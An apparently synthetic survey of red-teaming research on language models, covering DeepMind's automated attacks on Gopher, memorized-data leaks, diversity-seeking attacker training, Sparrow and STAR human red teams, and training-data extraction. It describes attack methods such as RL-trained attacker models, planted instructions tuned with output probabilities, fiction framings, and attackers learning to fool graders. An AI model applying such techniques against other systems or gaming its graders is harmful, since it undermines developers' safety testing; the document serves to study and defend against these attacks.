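# Adversarial and red-teaming research on language models at Google DeepMind

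## What red teaming a language model means, and who did it at DeepMind

Red teaming a language model means attacking it, in the interest of its owner or the public, to find failures before others exploit them. The practice is older than AI. Companies have long used groups of hackers to simulate attacks by hostile states, activists or their own insiders (Security Boulevard, *Google Launches Red Team to Secure AI Systems Against Attacks*, 2023). DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, applied the idea to language models in 2022, when *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues) proposed using one language model to write test questions for another. Later work at the laboratory looked for other failures, including models that repeat their training text word for word and assistants that a stranger can turn against their users.

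### The machinery under attack

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write a reply, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Because this choice usually involves chance, the same input can give different outputs, so researchers must try an attack many times to learn how often it works.

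The prompt is the model's input text, and it usually contains much more than the user's latest message. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a report on Google's Gemini models, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) treat the prompt as including the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the system has fetched. The model processes all of it as a single sequence of tokens.

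Developers build such a model in stages. In pre-training they adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across billions or trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the internet. This produces a base model, which continues any text in the style of its training text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. Many developers then train on human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. According to *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), these later stages can also give the model a consistent chat persona and train it to decline certain requests. Researchers call the result an aligned model. A cheaper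 way to make a chatbot is to put a hand-written introduction before every conversation and leave the parameters unchanged. The chatbot DeepMind attacked in 2022 was made this way.

Some assistants can also take actions. The developer lists functions in the prompt, such as one that fetches email and one that sends it. When the model outputs a correctly written call to one of them, outside software executes the call and adds the result to the prompt. A system that works through steps like these on a user's behalf is an agent. Tool use increases the risk because the model's output can have effects outside the conversation and text written by strangers can enter the prompt.

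How much an attacker can see also varies. With black-box access, an attacker sends inputs and sees only the outputs. With what Shi and colleagues call graybox access, an attacker can also read or estimate the probabilities that the model assigned to possible outputs. Suppose a planted instruction makes an assistant forward a password once in ten thousand runs, and a reworded version does so once in a thousand. An attacker with black-box access who tries each wording a few times will probably see every attempt fail. An attacker who can read the probabilities can see that the second wording is ten times as likely to work, and keep it. Shi and colleagues consider graybox access realistic even where a company does not offer it, because attackers often have indirect ways to estimate the probabilities.

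### How a red-team test differs from a benchmark

A benchmark tests every model with the same fixed questions, which makes scores easy to compare but limits the test to what its makers thought of. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study of human attackers, describes red teaming as an adaptive complement to benchmarks. The attacker explores, reads the model's response and tries something else.

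Researchers are still working out who should play the attacker. Perez and colleagues begin with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within 16 hours, after hostile users got it to post racist and sexually charged tweets. Microsoft said afterwards that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Perez and colleagues think people who write test questions by hand do find such gaps, but that their time is expensive, which limits the number and variety of questions. They therefore propose using a red model to write questions in bulk for the target model, the one under test. Three years later, Shi and colleagues gave a similar reason for automating their attacks on Gemini. New versions arrived so quickly, and outputs varied so much from run to run, that people could not keep up by hand.

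Automated red teaming also has blind spots, because a red model inherits biases from its training text and favors some topics over others. Weidinger and colleagues note a similar weakness in people, who tend to drift toward familiar or easy targets when they choose their attacks freely. Both groups of researchers present their methods as complements to other kinds of testing, which seems right to me only in the weak sense that neither method is complete.

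## Testing a DeepMind chatbot with questions written by another model

In February 2022, Perez and colleagues attacked Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a chatbot that ran on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The chatbot's hand-written prompt describes a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant, then gives a sample conversation showing that behavior. DeepMind had not trained the chatbot to refuse anything, so it was a much easier target than the chatbots companies sell now.

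Geoffrey Irving, who led DeepMind's scalable alignment team, supervised the work. Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, groups the paper with two of Irving's other projects as steps toward debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems criticize each other's answers in front of a human judge. Debate needs models that can find flaws in other models, and red teaming was a way to test that ability.

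### How the test works

The red model writes a question and the target model replies. A classifier, a model trained to sort texts into categories, then takes both and estimates the probability that the reply is offensive. Perez and colleagues counted a reply as a failure when that probability was 0.5 or higher. The tester needs only black-box access to the target. To test for a different harm, the tester replaces the classifier. A search for the right pattern of digits is enough to detect phone numbers.

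Gopher was both the red model and the target, with a different prompt for each role. Perez and colleagues considered this an advantage because they expected the topics of the red model's questions to overlap with the target's problems. In one case, the red model generated a question asking for a particular organization's email address, which the target had memorized.

The classifier was a smaller version of Gopher with 1.4 billion parameters. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned it on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, which contains conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. On that dataset, the classifier's labels matched the human labels 84.5% of the time.

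The questions also had to be ones a real user might ask. Earlier automated attacks on text models often searched for any string of characters that produced an error, which tended to look like gibberish. A language model writes ordinary sentences by default, and Perez and colleagues could usually steer it to a new topic by spending a few minutes on a one-sentence prompt.

### Four ways to write the questions

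In zero-shot generation, the red model is given no examples. Perez and colleagues prompted it with the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, followed by the number 1, and the model continued the list. The prompt contained no instruction to be provocative. They sampled until they had 500,000 different questions.

Stochastic few-shot generation adds five of those questions to the list before the red model continues it. The choice is random but weighted toward questions that have already drawn offensive replies. Each question has a weight of e^(r/T), where r is the classifier's score for the reply and T is the temperature, here 0.1. A question scored 0.9 is therefore e^8, or about 3,000, times as likely to be drawn as one scored 0.1. At a temperature of 1, it would be only about 2.2 times as likely.

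For supervised learning, Perez and colleagues fine-tuned the red model on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies. They trained the model for only one pass through the data, because more training would have made its questions less varied.

In reinforcement learning, the red model wrote a question, the target replied, and the training algorithm made high-scoring questions more probable. The score was −ln(1 − r), which is 0.7 when r is 0.5, 2.3 when r is 0.9 and 4.6 when r is 0.99. Increasing r from 0.9 to 0.99 raised the score as much as increasing it from 0 to 0.9, so the training kept rewarding questions that made the classifier more certain. Any output without a question mark scored −3.

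With that score alone, the red model could end up writing its single best question over and over. Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from its starting point, the red model they had already fine-tuned. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In its usual form, the penalty is ln 2, about 0.7, when a model puts all its probability on a word the starting model would have picked half the time. If the starting model would have picked the word once in a thousand times, the penalty is ln 1000, about 6.9. Training minimized α times the KL penalty plus (1 − α) times the reinforcement learning loss. Perez and colleagues tried α at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3, and the lower values let the red model move further from the starting model to raise its score.

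### More offensive replies, fewer kinds of question

The 500,000 zero-shot questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The other methods raised that rate, and most also made the questions more alike.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Stochastic few-shot, T = 0.1 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
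| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| People (Bot-Adversarial Dialogue) | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences a question shares with its closest match among 1,000 others from the same method. Three other measures of variety rank the methods that use the 280-billion-parameter red model in the same order as Self-BLEU.

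At α = 0.3 the red model drew an offensive reply 42.3% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Training had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Invisibility was a real weakness for the chatbot. When its replies to the zero-shot questions mentioned invisibility, often as a superpower useful for spying on people, the classifier flagged 46.3% of them as offensive. The 42.3% rate therefore largely reflects one type of question, and a developer who fixed that weakness might see most of it vanish. The 3.7% rate for the zero-shot questions comes from a much wider range of questions and is a better guide to how the chatbot would behave with ordinary users.

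Perez and colleagues consider varied questions useful for coverage and difficult ones useful for imitating a determined attacker. An experiment in the appendix suggests that the trade-off between variety and difficulty is weaker than the table implies. They repeated the few-shot method with a 7-billion-parameter red model and lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.001, so that almost every example came from the top of the list. Offensive replies rose from 5.4% to 13.4%, while Self-BLEU hardly moved, from 33.1 to 33.7. However, the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 6.8% to 36.1%, which is a drawback if the aim is to find harmless questions that draw offensive replies.

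Perez and colleagues also used the failures to diagnose the chatbot's problems. They sorted the 18,444 questions into 100 clusters by the words they contained. One cluster asked what the chatbot would do without rules or consequences, and the chatbot tended to go along with the premise. Others asked for embarrassing moments or favorite things and drew vulgar replies. The researchers also listed the 100 phrases most closely tied to offensive replies. One of them led to a joke about dyslexic people that occurs 546 times in Gopher's training text.

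### The comparison with human attackers

The last row of the table covers 2,598 conversation-opening questions that people were paid to write for the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. These questions were about as varied as those generated by reinforcement learning at α = 0.4, and they drew offensive replies about as often. But more than a third of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot ones. The failures also differed, since 37 of the 100 phrases most closely tied to offensive replies appear nowhere in the human dataset.

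I would not conclude from this that the red model was as good as a person. People had written their questions to provoke other chatbots, while the red model was trained with reinforcement learning on this target's own replies, to satisfy the same classifier that later graded both sides. A fairer comparison would have had people attack Gopher directly, as DeepMind had them do with a later chatbot, Sparrow. The evidence that the two approaches find different things is stronger, because it doesn't depend on which scored higher.

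### Leaked text and contact details

Perez and colleagues then searched the replies to the 500,000 zero-shot questions for text copied from the training data. They counted a reply as a leak if it shared 13 consecutive words with a training document, ignoring capitals and missing punctuation. They found 1,709 leaks, about one in 300 replies. In 821 of them, the passage occurs exactly once in the training data, so the model could repeat text that had not been widely copied.

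Some of these leaks are harmless, such as a famous quotation given to a user who asked for one (106 replies answered such requests). Others are harder to excuse. For example, when asked about influential books, the chatbot listed a blogger's favorites from the training data as its own. In 393 cases it put quotation marks around the copied words, so an attacker would know exactly which part to look up.

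To find replies containing contact details, the researchers changed the red model's prompt so that it wrote questions asking for a particular kind of information. They generated 100,000 questions for each kind and searched the replies for matching patterns.

| Kind of information | Replies containing it | Different items | Items found in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 |
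| Email addresses | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 |
| US Social Security numbers | 1,006 | 825 | 32 |

Most of the items were made up. Of the 32 Social Security numbers found in the training data, 31 looked fake and one might have been real. About 200 of the phone numbers belonged to helplines, including suicide and poison control lines, and the chatbot sometimes gave these out in the wrong context. It also gave a hospital's number as its own. Phone numbers that occur fewer than 100 times in the training data were almost always out of place, and Perez and colleagues suggest blocking rare numbers. Some of the 72 numbers that occur only once belonged to real cell phones.

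### Bias between groups, and whole conversations

Some harms only show up across many replies. A chatbot might be ruder about one group than others on average without ever saying anything terrible about it. Researchers usually test for this with a list of groups they already suspect of being treated badly, which misses any group they didn't think of. Perez and colleagues had the red model write the list instead. It produced 10,000 group names from 31 examples, and 100,000 question templates with a gap for the group's name from 20 offensive questions written by people.

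The chatbot was most often offensive about majority groups, such as white men, and least often about groups such as Jains and Sufi Muslims. Perez and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot's prompt, which stresses respect and inclusion, but they did not test that explanation by changing the prompt. The classifier is another possible cause, since it may flag remarks about some groups more often than similar remarks about others. The list of groups, which included gnomes and people who like brunch, also needed human review.

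In the last experiment, the red model and the chatbot held 4,000 conversations per method, each up to 16 turns long. When the red model's prompt or examples were hostile, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. A reply was also more likely to be offensive when more of the earlier replies had been. Perez and colleagues conclude that offensive replies lead to more offensive replies and that developers should end such conversations early.

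Offensive replies could plausibly lead to more of them, since the chatbot's earlier replies are part of the text it continues, but the numbers don't establish this. A conversation with five offensive replies in a row probably has a more provocative topic or a more hostile red model, and either could produce the sixth. A direct test would replace an offensive reply with a polite one and let the conversation continue.

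### Misuse, and repairs that stayed on paper

In the closing discussion, Perez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could use the same method to attack commercial models automatically and at scale. The developer has to stop every attack, because an outsider needs only one to work. Outsiders may also look for harms the developer never thought of, which the developer's classifier would not help to catch. An attack that works on one model often works on another, so outsiders can develop their attacks on a different model first.

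The developer has advantages too. It can run as many tests as it can pay for, while limiting how many requests outside users send. It can compare replies with private training data and look inside the model. It also knows more about the model than outsiders do, although Perez and colleagues expect this to be of limited help because attackers can develop their attacks on a similar model. In their view, the most important advantage is that the developer can test the model first and fix failures before release.

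Perez and colleagues propose several fixes but test none of them. The proposals include deleting offensive jokes from the training data, blocking certain phrases, giving a stock answer to requests for quotations and rewriting the chatbot's prompt. They also suggest training the chatbot to make its bad replies less probable, or training it together with the red model so that each round of attacks leads to a round of repairs. Because these fixes are untested, the paper provides evidence about finding failures but little about how easily they can be removed.

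### What the counts leave out

The main experiment's results depend on the classifier. Perez and colleagues warn that a poor classifier can raise many false alarms, and even a decent one can when failures are rare. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, the 500,000 replies would produce about 9,800 false alarms, more than half of the 18,444 replies counted as failures. The real rate may be much lower, but the paper does not give one for these replies. Some of the flags are also debatable. In one of the replies flagged with the most confidence, the chatbot imagines going back in time to kill the infant Hitler.

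The researchers caught one such bias in the classifier, which rated the red model's questions as offensive 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. The classifier had learned to associate offense with whoever spoke first, because a hostile human opened every conversation in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. Putting "Hello" in front of each question removed the effect. The researchers noticed the bias because the ratio looked odd, and they could easily have missed a subtler one.

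Missed failures are a bigger problem, because nobody sees them. The red model, the target and the classifier were all versions of Gopher. If Gopher's training text contains few examples of some kind of remark being taken as an insult, the red model is less likely to provoke that remark and the classifier is less likely to flag it. Fine-tuning the classifier on human labels corrects some of its share of the problem. For the red model, Perez and colleagues rely mainly on generating many questions. Half a million questions will include some on unusual topics, but this helps little with a topic the red model almost never raises.

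For the same reason, a clean result would not show that a model is safe. If 500,000 independent questions produced no failures, a standard statistical rule would put the true failure rate below about 6 in a million, with 95% confidence. That estimate would apply only to questions like the ones the red model writes, and only to failures the classifier can recognize. For example, the search for home addresses found a single match, apparently made up, and Perez and colleagues concluded that the risk was low. But their search pattern required the name of a city from a fixed list, so it would have missed a street address given without one.

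### Attempts to restore variety, 2024

Two papers from 2024 addressed the loss of variety in generated questions, which had left so many of them about invisibility. The models in both papers are now outdated, but the papers explain the problem well.

In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) argue that reinforcement learning makes a red model's questions less varied because nothing in the score rewards new ones. Once the red model finds a few questions that work, repeating them is the safest way to score well. A stronger KL penalty preserves variety by keeping the red model close to the original model, which may be bad at red teaming. Hong and colleagues instead added two bonuses to the score, one for questions that differed in wording and meaning from everything the red model had written before, and another for keeping its choice of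 words less predictable.

On a small target, GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, this method drew about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning but used more varied prompts. On models that follow instructions, it drew more toxic replies and also used more varied prompts. Hong and colleagues also point out that varied prompts can still leave gaps in coverage. Ten very different questions would score well on any measure of variety but could miss most of the ways a model fails.

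At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) split red teaming into two steps in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. A language model first wrote many different goals, each with a yes-or-no question for grading. Reinforcement learning then trained an attacker to reach them. In the full version, the attacker made several attempts in a row and earned a higher score when a new attempt differed in style from the earlier ones. To measure style, the researchers turned each attack into a list of numbers representing its content, removed the part that reflected the goal and compared what was left.

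They tested this on GPT-4 Turbo, next to their own versions of the earlier methods.

| Method | Success rate | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example in the prompt, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning as in Perez and colleagues | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty bonus as in Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Multi-step reinforcement learning with style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

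The first two rows show the old trade-off, and the method in the last row gives up some success for much more variety. The success column counts any reply that OpenAI's general content filter flagged. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the attacks achieved their assigned goals, the multi-step methods succeeded only 3% of the time, and a simpler, single-step version succeeded 15% of the time. The attacker had mostly learned to set off the general filter and ignore the particular goal. Results also varied widely between training runs, especially for the novelty bonus, whose attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their variety scores. Beutel and colleagues also warn that an attacker trained against an automatic grader may learn to fool the grader without ever finding a weakness in the target. This warning applies equally to the 2022 experiment.

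### Automated red teaming in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Google was using automated red teaming throughout its testing of Gemini. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) cites the 2022 paper and describes a game between populations of attackers and the model under test. The attackers are prompted Gemini models, and the judges are also Gemini models, some of them fine-tuned for judging. The judges also look for unhelpful replies, which matters because a model that refuses everything would pass a test for offensive language. As with Gopher, the models may share blind spots, because the attackers, the judges and the model under test all come from one family.

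*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made an 8-billion-parameter model a better attacker, but that its successful attacks were still less varied on average than the untrained model's. The difference was small, probably because each prompt supplied a specific goal and a suggested disguise. Among the trained models, the more successful ones were also more varied, which is evidence against a strict trade-off between success and variety. Adding a reward for variety helped in some runs and ruined others.

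Another line of work changes the training objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to get the highest score, whereas a method called GFlowNets trains it to produce each output in proportion to its score, so it can generate many decent attacks as well as the best one. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) extends an earlier use of this method to attacks in Turkish. This is useful because developers learn little about failures in other languages from a red model that writes only in English.

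Narrowing also occurs in tests of agents. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an automated attacker working without human guidance converged on a small set of templates that imitated official sources, such as compliance policies. Attacks tuned on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 worked better on Google's Gemini-3-Pro than on other GPT models. Perez and colleagues had warned about this kind of transfer between models.

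*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a large-scale trial of joint training, which the 2022 paper only proposed. OpenAI trained an attacker at the same time as the models it attacks, rewarding the attacker for causing failures and the defenders for resisting and finishing their original task. The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. In smaller experiments, defenders trained this way were more robust than defenders trained against a fixed attacker, which supports the 2022 proposal.

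Wallace and colleagues also report that in early trials with a single defender, the attacker often ended up producing only a narrow class of attacks. Adding many defenders with different strengths led it to target the particular weakness of each. Many attacks that had worked on one of nine models failed when tried on the other eight, so the attacker was not relying on a single trick that worked on every model.

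Most of this work concerns prompt injection, as do the robustness gains that Wallace and colleagues report for GPT-5.6. They also trained the attacker to elicit harmful output, using a detailed scoring guide instead of a simple offensive-or-not classifier. Two filters keep the attacker from succeeding too easily. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for it in another form, such as a translation. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

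A much smaller experiment fits the finding about single defenders. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) trained one attacker against one defender, both publicly downloadable models, and repeated the run three times. On 26 test behaviors, the share of first attempts that succeeded rose from almost zero to between 58% and 85%, while the variety of attacks for each behavior fell by 37% to 39%. Part of that fall may be due to attacks getting longer, since it was about 30% when attacks of similar length were compared. The attacker increasingly presented requests as fiction or hypotheticals. This approach accounted for none of its 20 successes before training and 63% of its successes near the end.

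In two of the three runs, variety rose before it fell, so a developer who checked early would have seen no problem. Tava decided when to stop after looking at interim results and ran no comparison with a fixed defender, so the experiment cannot show that joint training caused the narrowing. It does show how far one of the 2022 paper's reassurances has weakened. Perez and colleagues had counted on companies to limit how many requests an outsider could send. Each of Tava's runs generated 36,864 training attacks on a single graphics processor, and no company can limit requests to a downloaded model.

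## Tests by human attackers: Sparrow and STAR

Unlike the classifier in the Gopher experiment, human testers can report harms that nobody thought to define, and they can explain why a borderline reply is or isn't acceptable. Some also know from experience what insults aimed at their own group sound like. DeepMind relied on these strengths in two studies, Sparrow in 2022 and STAR in 2024.

### Sparrow: one rule at a time

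Sparrow was a research chatbot that answered questions and could search the web for evidence. DeepMind presented it in September 2022, seven months after the Gopher experiment. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese and colleagues (2022) divided good behavior into separate rules in plain language, including rules against threats, insults, harmful advice and pretending to be human. In each adversarial conversation, a participant received one rule and tried to trick the chatbot into breaking it.

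People told only to look for harm may disagree about what counts as harm. When Glaese and colleagues compared their specific rules with a single general one, agreement between raters was 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for the general rule, where 1 is perfect agreement. But attackers who are assigned rules look only where the developer already expects trouble. This seems to have mattered little here, since only 19 of the 566 dialogues in the comparison showed harms outside the specific rules. However, people given a vague task may also look for harms they already know, which would keep that number low.

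DeepMind then used the conversations to train a rule model, a classifier that estimates whether the chatbot has broken a given rule. Successful attacks gave the classifier examples of violations, and failed attacks gave it examples of compliance. DeepMind used the rule model's scores in reinforcement learning, along with scores from a second model that predicted which answers people would prefer. Participants kept attacking the chatbot during training, and DeepMind added their new conversations to the data. Sparrow's developers thus used human attackers to run the kind of attack-and-repair cycle that Perez and colleagues had only proposed.

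Even after Sparrow was trained, participants could get it to break a rule 8% of the time. The comparison model was DeepMind's Chinchilla language model, given a hand-written prompt like the one that had turned Gopher into a chatbot. It broke the rules roughly three times as often, according to Google DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022).

The threefold difference between the chatbots is more informative than Sparrow's 8% rate, because participants were trying to do the same thing to both. The 8% depends on how skilled and patient the participants were. Their final attacks also came from the same kind of exercise as the attacks in the training data, so the rate is weak evidence of how often a new kind of attack would succeed. It can't be compared with Gopher's 3.7%, because the red model in that test wasn't instructed to provoke Gopher.

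Anthropic gave its attackers much more freedom that year. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 crowdworkers to make the model behave badly, without defining "harmful", and collected 38,961 attacks. About 50 of the crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Attackers broke models with a prompt describing a harmless assistant about as easily as models without one, although earlier tests with fixed questions had suggested that such a prompt worked well.

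### STAR: instructions assembled from parts

Weidinger and colleagues designed STAR to keep attackers from drifting toward familiar or easy targets. Software assembled the instructions for each conversation from up to five parameters:

- the rule to break
- how hard to push (low, medium or high)
- a use to imitate, such as looking something up
- a topic, which the attacker chose before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target

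The software drew all the values at random except the topic. The groups came from four labels for race and three for gender, plus combinations such as Asian women. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations, averaging 16 turns, with a Google model that the paper does not name. A partly overlapping group of 286 people judged the results, bringing the total to 313 participants.

Because the software assigned the groups at random, the researchers could compare them afterwards without collecting more data. They found no significant difference between races or between genders taken separately, but the combination of the two did matter. The model produced stereotypes about some women of color more readily than about white men. The detailed pattern comes from exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated.

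Each added parameter can increase the number of conversations needed for such comparisons. Four races and two genders give eight combinations. If the researchers also compared five age groups within each, they would have 40 combinations and need about five times as many conversations for the same precision. Attackers can also keep only a limited number of instructions in mind at once.

### Did the attackers cover more ground?

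Weidinger and colleagues compared STAR with three other collections, taking at most 4,000 dialogues from each. The first was Anthropic's, the second came from a three-day public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, and the third consisted of real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. Software grouped all the dialogues by content into 20 themes. The shares below are calculated from the counts the researchers published.

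| Collection | Most common theme | Share of dialogues in it | Share in the top three themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR (Weidinger and colleagues) | Gender and race bias, women | 25% | 56% |
| Anthropic (Ganguli and colleagues) | Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | 52% |
| DEF CON contest | Refusals and AI training | 18% | 43% |
| Flagged by users | Advice and recommendations | 30% | 55% |

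By this count, STAR's attacks were no more spread out than those in the other red-teaming collections. The paper's main text reports low clustering compared with those collections, but the caption of its map of the dialogues calls coverage and clustering "similar".

There is better evidence that the instructions controlled what people attacked. STAR's three most common themes were bias against women, racism and medical questions, all of which the instructions had directed people to target. Attacks were also spread fairly evenly across the demographic groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, for whom the researchers could not recruit enough participants. But the collections came from different people attacking different models, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the instructions.

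About 13% of the flagged conversations concerned software or image analysis, a theme absent from the STAR dialogues. Unlike ordinary users, STAR's attackers could not upload files, which may explain part of the difference.

### Who decides whether a reply is harmful

When an attack targeted a demographic group, Weidinger and colleagues normally had members of that group judge the model's reply. They argue that these people recognize the insults and have the strongest claim to decide what offends them. Medical professionals judged medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. The researchers also had people outside the targeted group rate some of the dialogues to see whether matching by group made a difference.

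Members of the targeted group said the model had broken the hate speech rule more often than outsiders did, in 50% of cases compared with 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper's text gives a much larger gap for the two rules combined, 45% against 30%, but its tables give 38% or 39% for outsiders. The 30% is probably an error, since outsiders flagged about 41% of cases under each rule separately.

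Members also objected more often to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when the model didn't challenge a user's offensive remark. The data don't show who was right, so the case for matching rests partly on the argument about who has the better claim to judge.

The researchers also had half of the attackers target their own group, expecting them to know the relevant insults and stereotypes better. This made no clear difference, as members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%.

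Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their choice. If their ratings were two or more steps apart, a third person, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations before giving another rating. The researchers kept all three ratings. This procedure misses some real disagreements. A rater who chose "probably broke" and one who chose "probably didn't" disagree about whether the rule was broken, but their ratings are only one step apart, so no arbitrator read the conversation.

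Overall agreement was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some raters had read the instructions differently. Others disagreed about questions the safety policy had left open, such as whether a story about prejudice promotes prejudice, whether a disclaimer excuses a list of stereotypes, and whether a model has broken the rule if an attacker tricks it into a harmful reply. A developer has to answer these questions before a failure rate means much, and the written explanations show which ones need an answer.

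There is less evidence that arbitration improves the final labels. Weidinger and colleagues read the arbitrators' explanations and found them thoughtful, but did not compare arbitration with a simpler procedure, such as asking a third person who had not seen the first two opinions.

### Why the rates are hard to repeat

STAR took 3,236 hours of paid work, or about 23 minutes per conversation including the judging. All participants lived in the United States, and all attacks were in English. A developer could repeat the exercise for every new model, but would need similar people each time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a red team's makeup and instructions can significantly change the results.

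Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested how instructions affect an attacker's success rate. They took the instructions from five real exercises with human attackers, including Anthropic's, and rewrote them into 45 versions. They gave every version to the same automated attacker and ran 22,500 attacks on five publicly downloadable models. Instructions that named either a broad category of harm or one specific harm led to more successes than instructions that fell between the two in specificity. Instructions with examples had higher success rates, while those with explicit definitions of harm had lower ones.

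The attacker was a language model, so human attackers might respond differently. Even so, a developer who rewords the instructions between two releases can't tell from the rates alone whether the new model is safer. STAR partly solves this problem because a developer can reuse the same parameters. The human attackers will still vary, and they lose some freedom to discover new failures if the rules never change.

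### Human red teams for Gemini

Google now uses human red teams as one check among several and publishes little about their results. The *AI Responsibility Update* (2025) distinguishes content-focused red teaming from security-focused red teaming, which simulates real attacks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes specialist teams for content-focused red teaming, separate from the group that develops the model, that look for violations of the safety policies and pass high-level findings to the developers.

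These teams reported that Gemini 3 Pro met the child-safety thresholds for launch and performed as well as or better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on content safety generally. They also searched more widely than before for problems outside the strict policies and found "no egregious concerns". The card doesn't give the number of testers, the number of conversations or the testers' success rate. Its published safety percentages come from automated tests. The card also lists possible deterioration over long conversations among the model's main risks. Human testers who have time for such conversations are well placed to look for it.

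According to *Gemini 2.5*, Google paid a small number of outside groups to design their own tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro and let them turn the safety filters down or off. Some worked by hand and others automated their attacks. In one exercise, experts in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics played malicious actors planning a mission. The model gave them detailed and often accurate information in some scenarios, but its steps were too general to enable an attack. Outsiders who choose their own methods can also cover risks that internal tests miss. One group tested for radicalization and harms to democracy, for which Google had no closely matching internal tests.

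Google's own experts then rated the severity of the groups' findings, which the report summarizes in words. This is still more than Google had disclosed before. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave the company a lower score because Google's 2024 Gemini report named three types of external testing but gave none of the results.

The outside groups had access to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro for several weeks but never tested the final version. When the report appeared, they had not tested the cheaper Flash models, because the program concentrates on the most capable models. Google DeepMind has continued to release models quickly. Its *Model cards* lists seven cards for Gemini and related models that the company published or updated between August 26 and November 5, 2026. The August card, for a group of audio models, still includes red teaming among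 the safety checks. But the safety scores in *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, a July 2026 card, again come only from automated tests.

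## Measuring memorized text where the training data can be checked

A computer can determine whether a reply copies the training data, provided the researchers have that data. This leaves less room for disagreement than judging whether a reply is harmful, which STAR's raters often disagreed about. In November 2023, Nasr and colleagues checked replies for copied text to measure how much memorized text an attacker could get from 18 language models, and used the same method to verify their attack on ChatGPT.

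### Two definitions and a large gap

Let Gen(p) be the text that a model generates from a prompt p. A passage x from the training data is extractably memorized if an attacker without access to that data can construct a prompt p for which Gen(p) = x, meaning that the output matches x word for word. To test for discoverable memorization, a tester with access to the training data splits a training passage into a beginning p and a continuation x, then gives the model p. The continuation is discoverably memorized if Gen(p) = x.

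Suppose the training data include an email that ends with a phone number. A tester can prompt the model with the opening of the email and check whether it produces the number. An attacker who has never seen the email has to find a prompt some other way.

Before 2023, the two measures gave very different results. Many models could complete roughly 1% of their training data when given about 50 tokens of context, but a 2021 extraction attack had verified only 600 passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, or about 0.00001% of its training data. Nasr and colleagues found that the gap existed mostly because attacks had been working but nobody could confirm it, rather than because the true beginnings of training passages work far better than any prompt an attacker could devise. The 2021 team had to search Google by hand for each suspicious output.

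### Looking up a billion tokens

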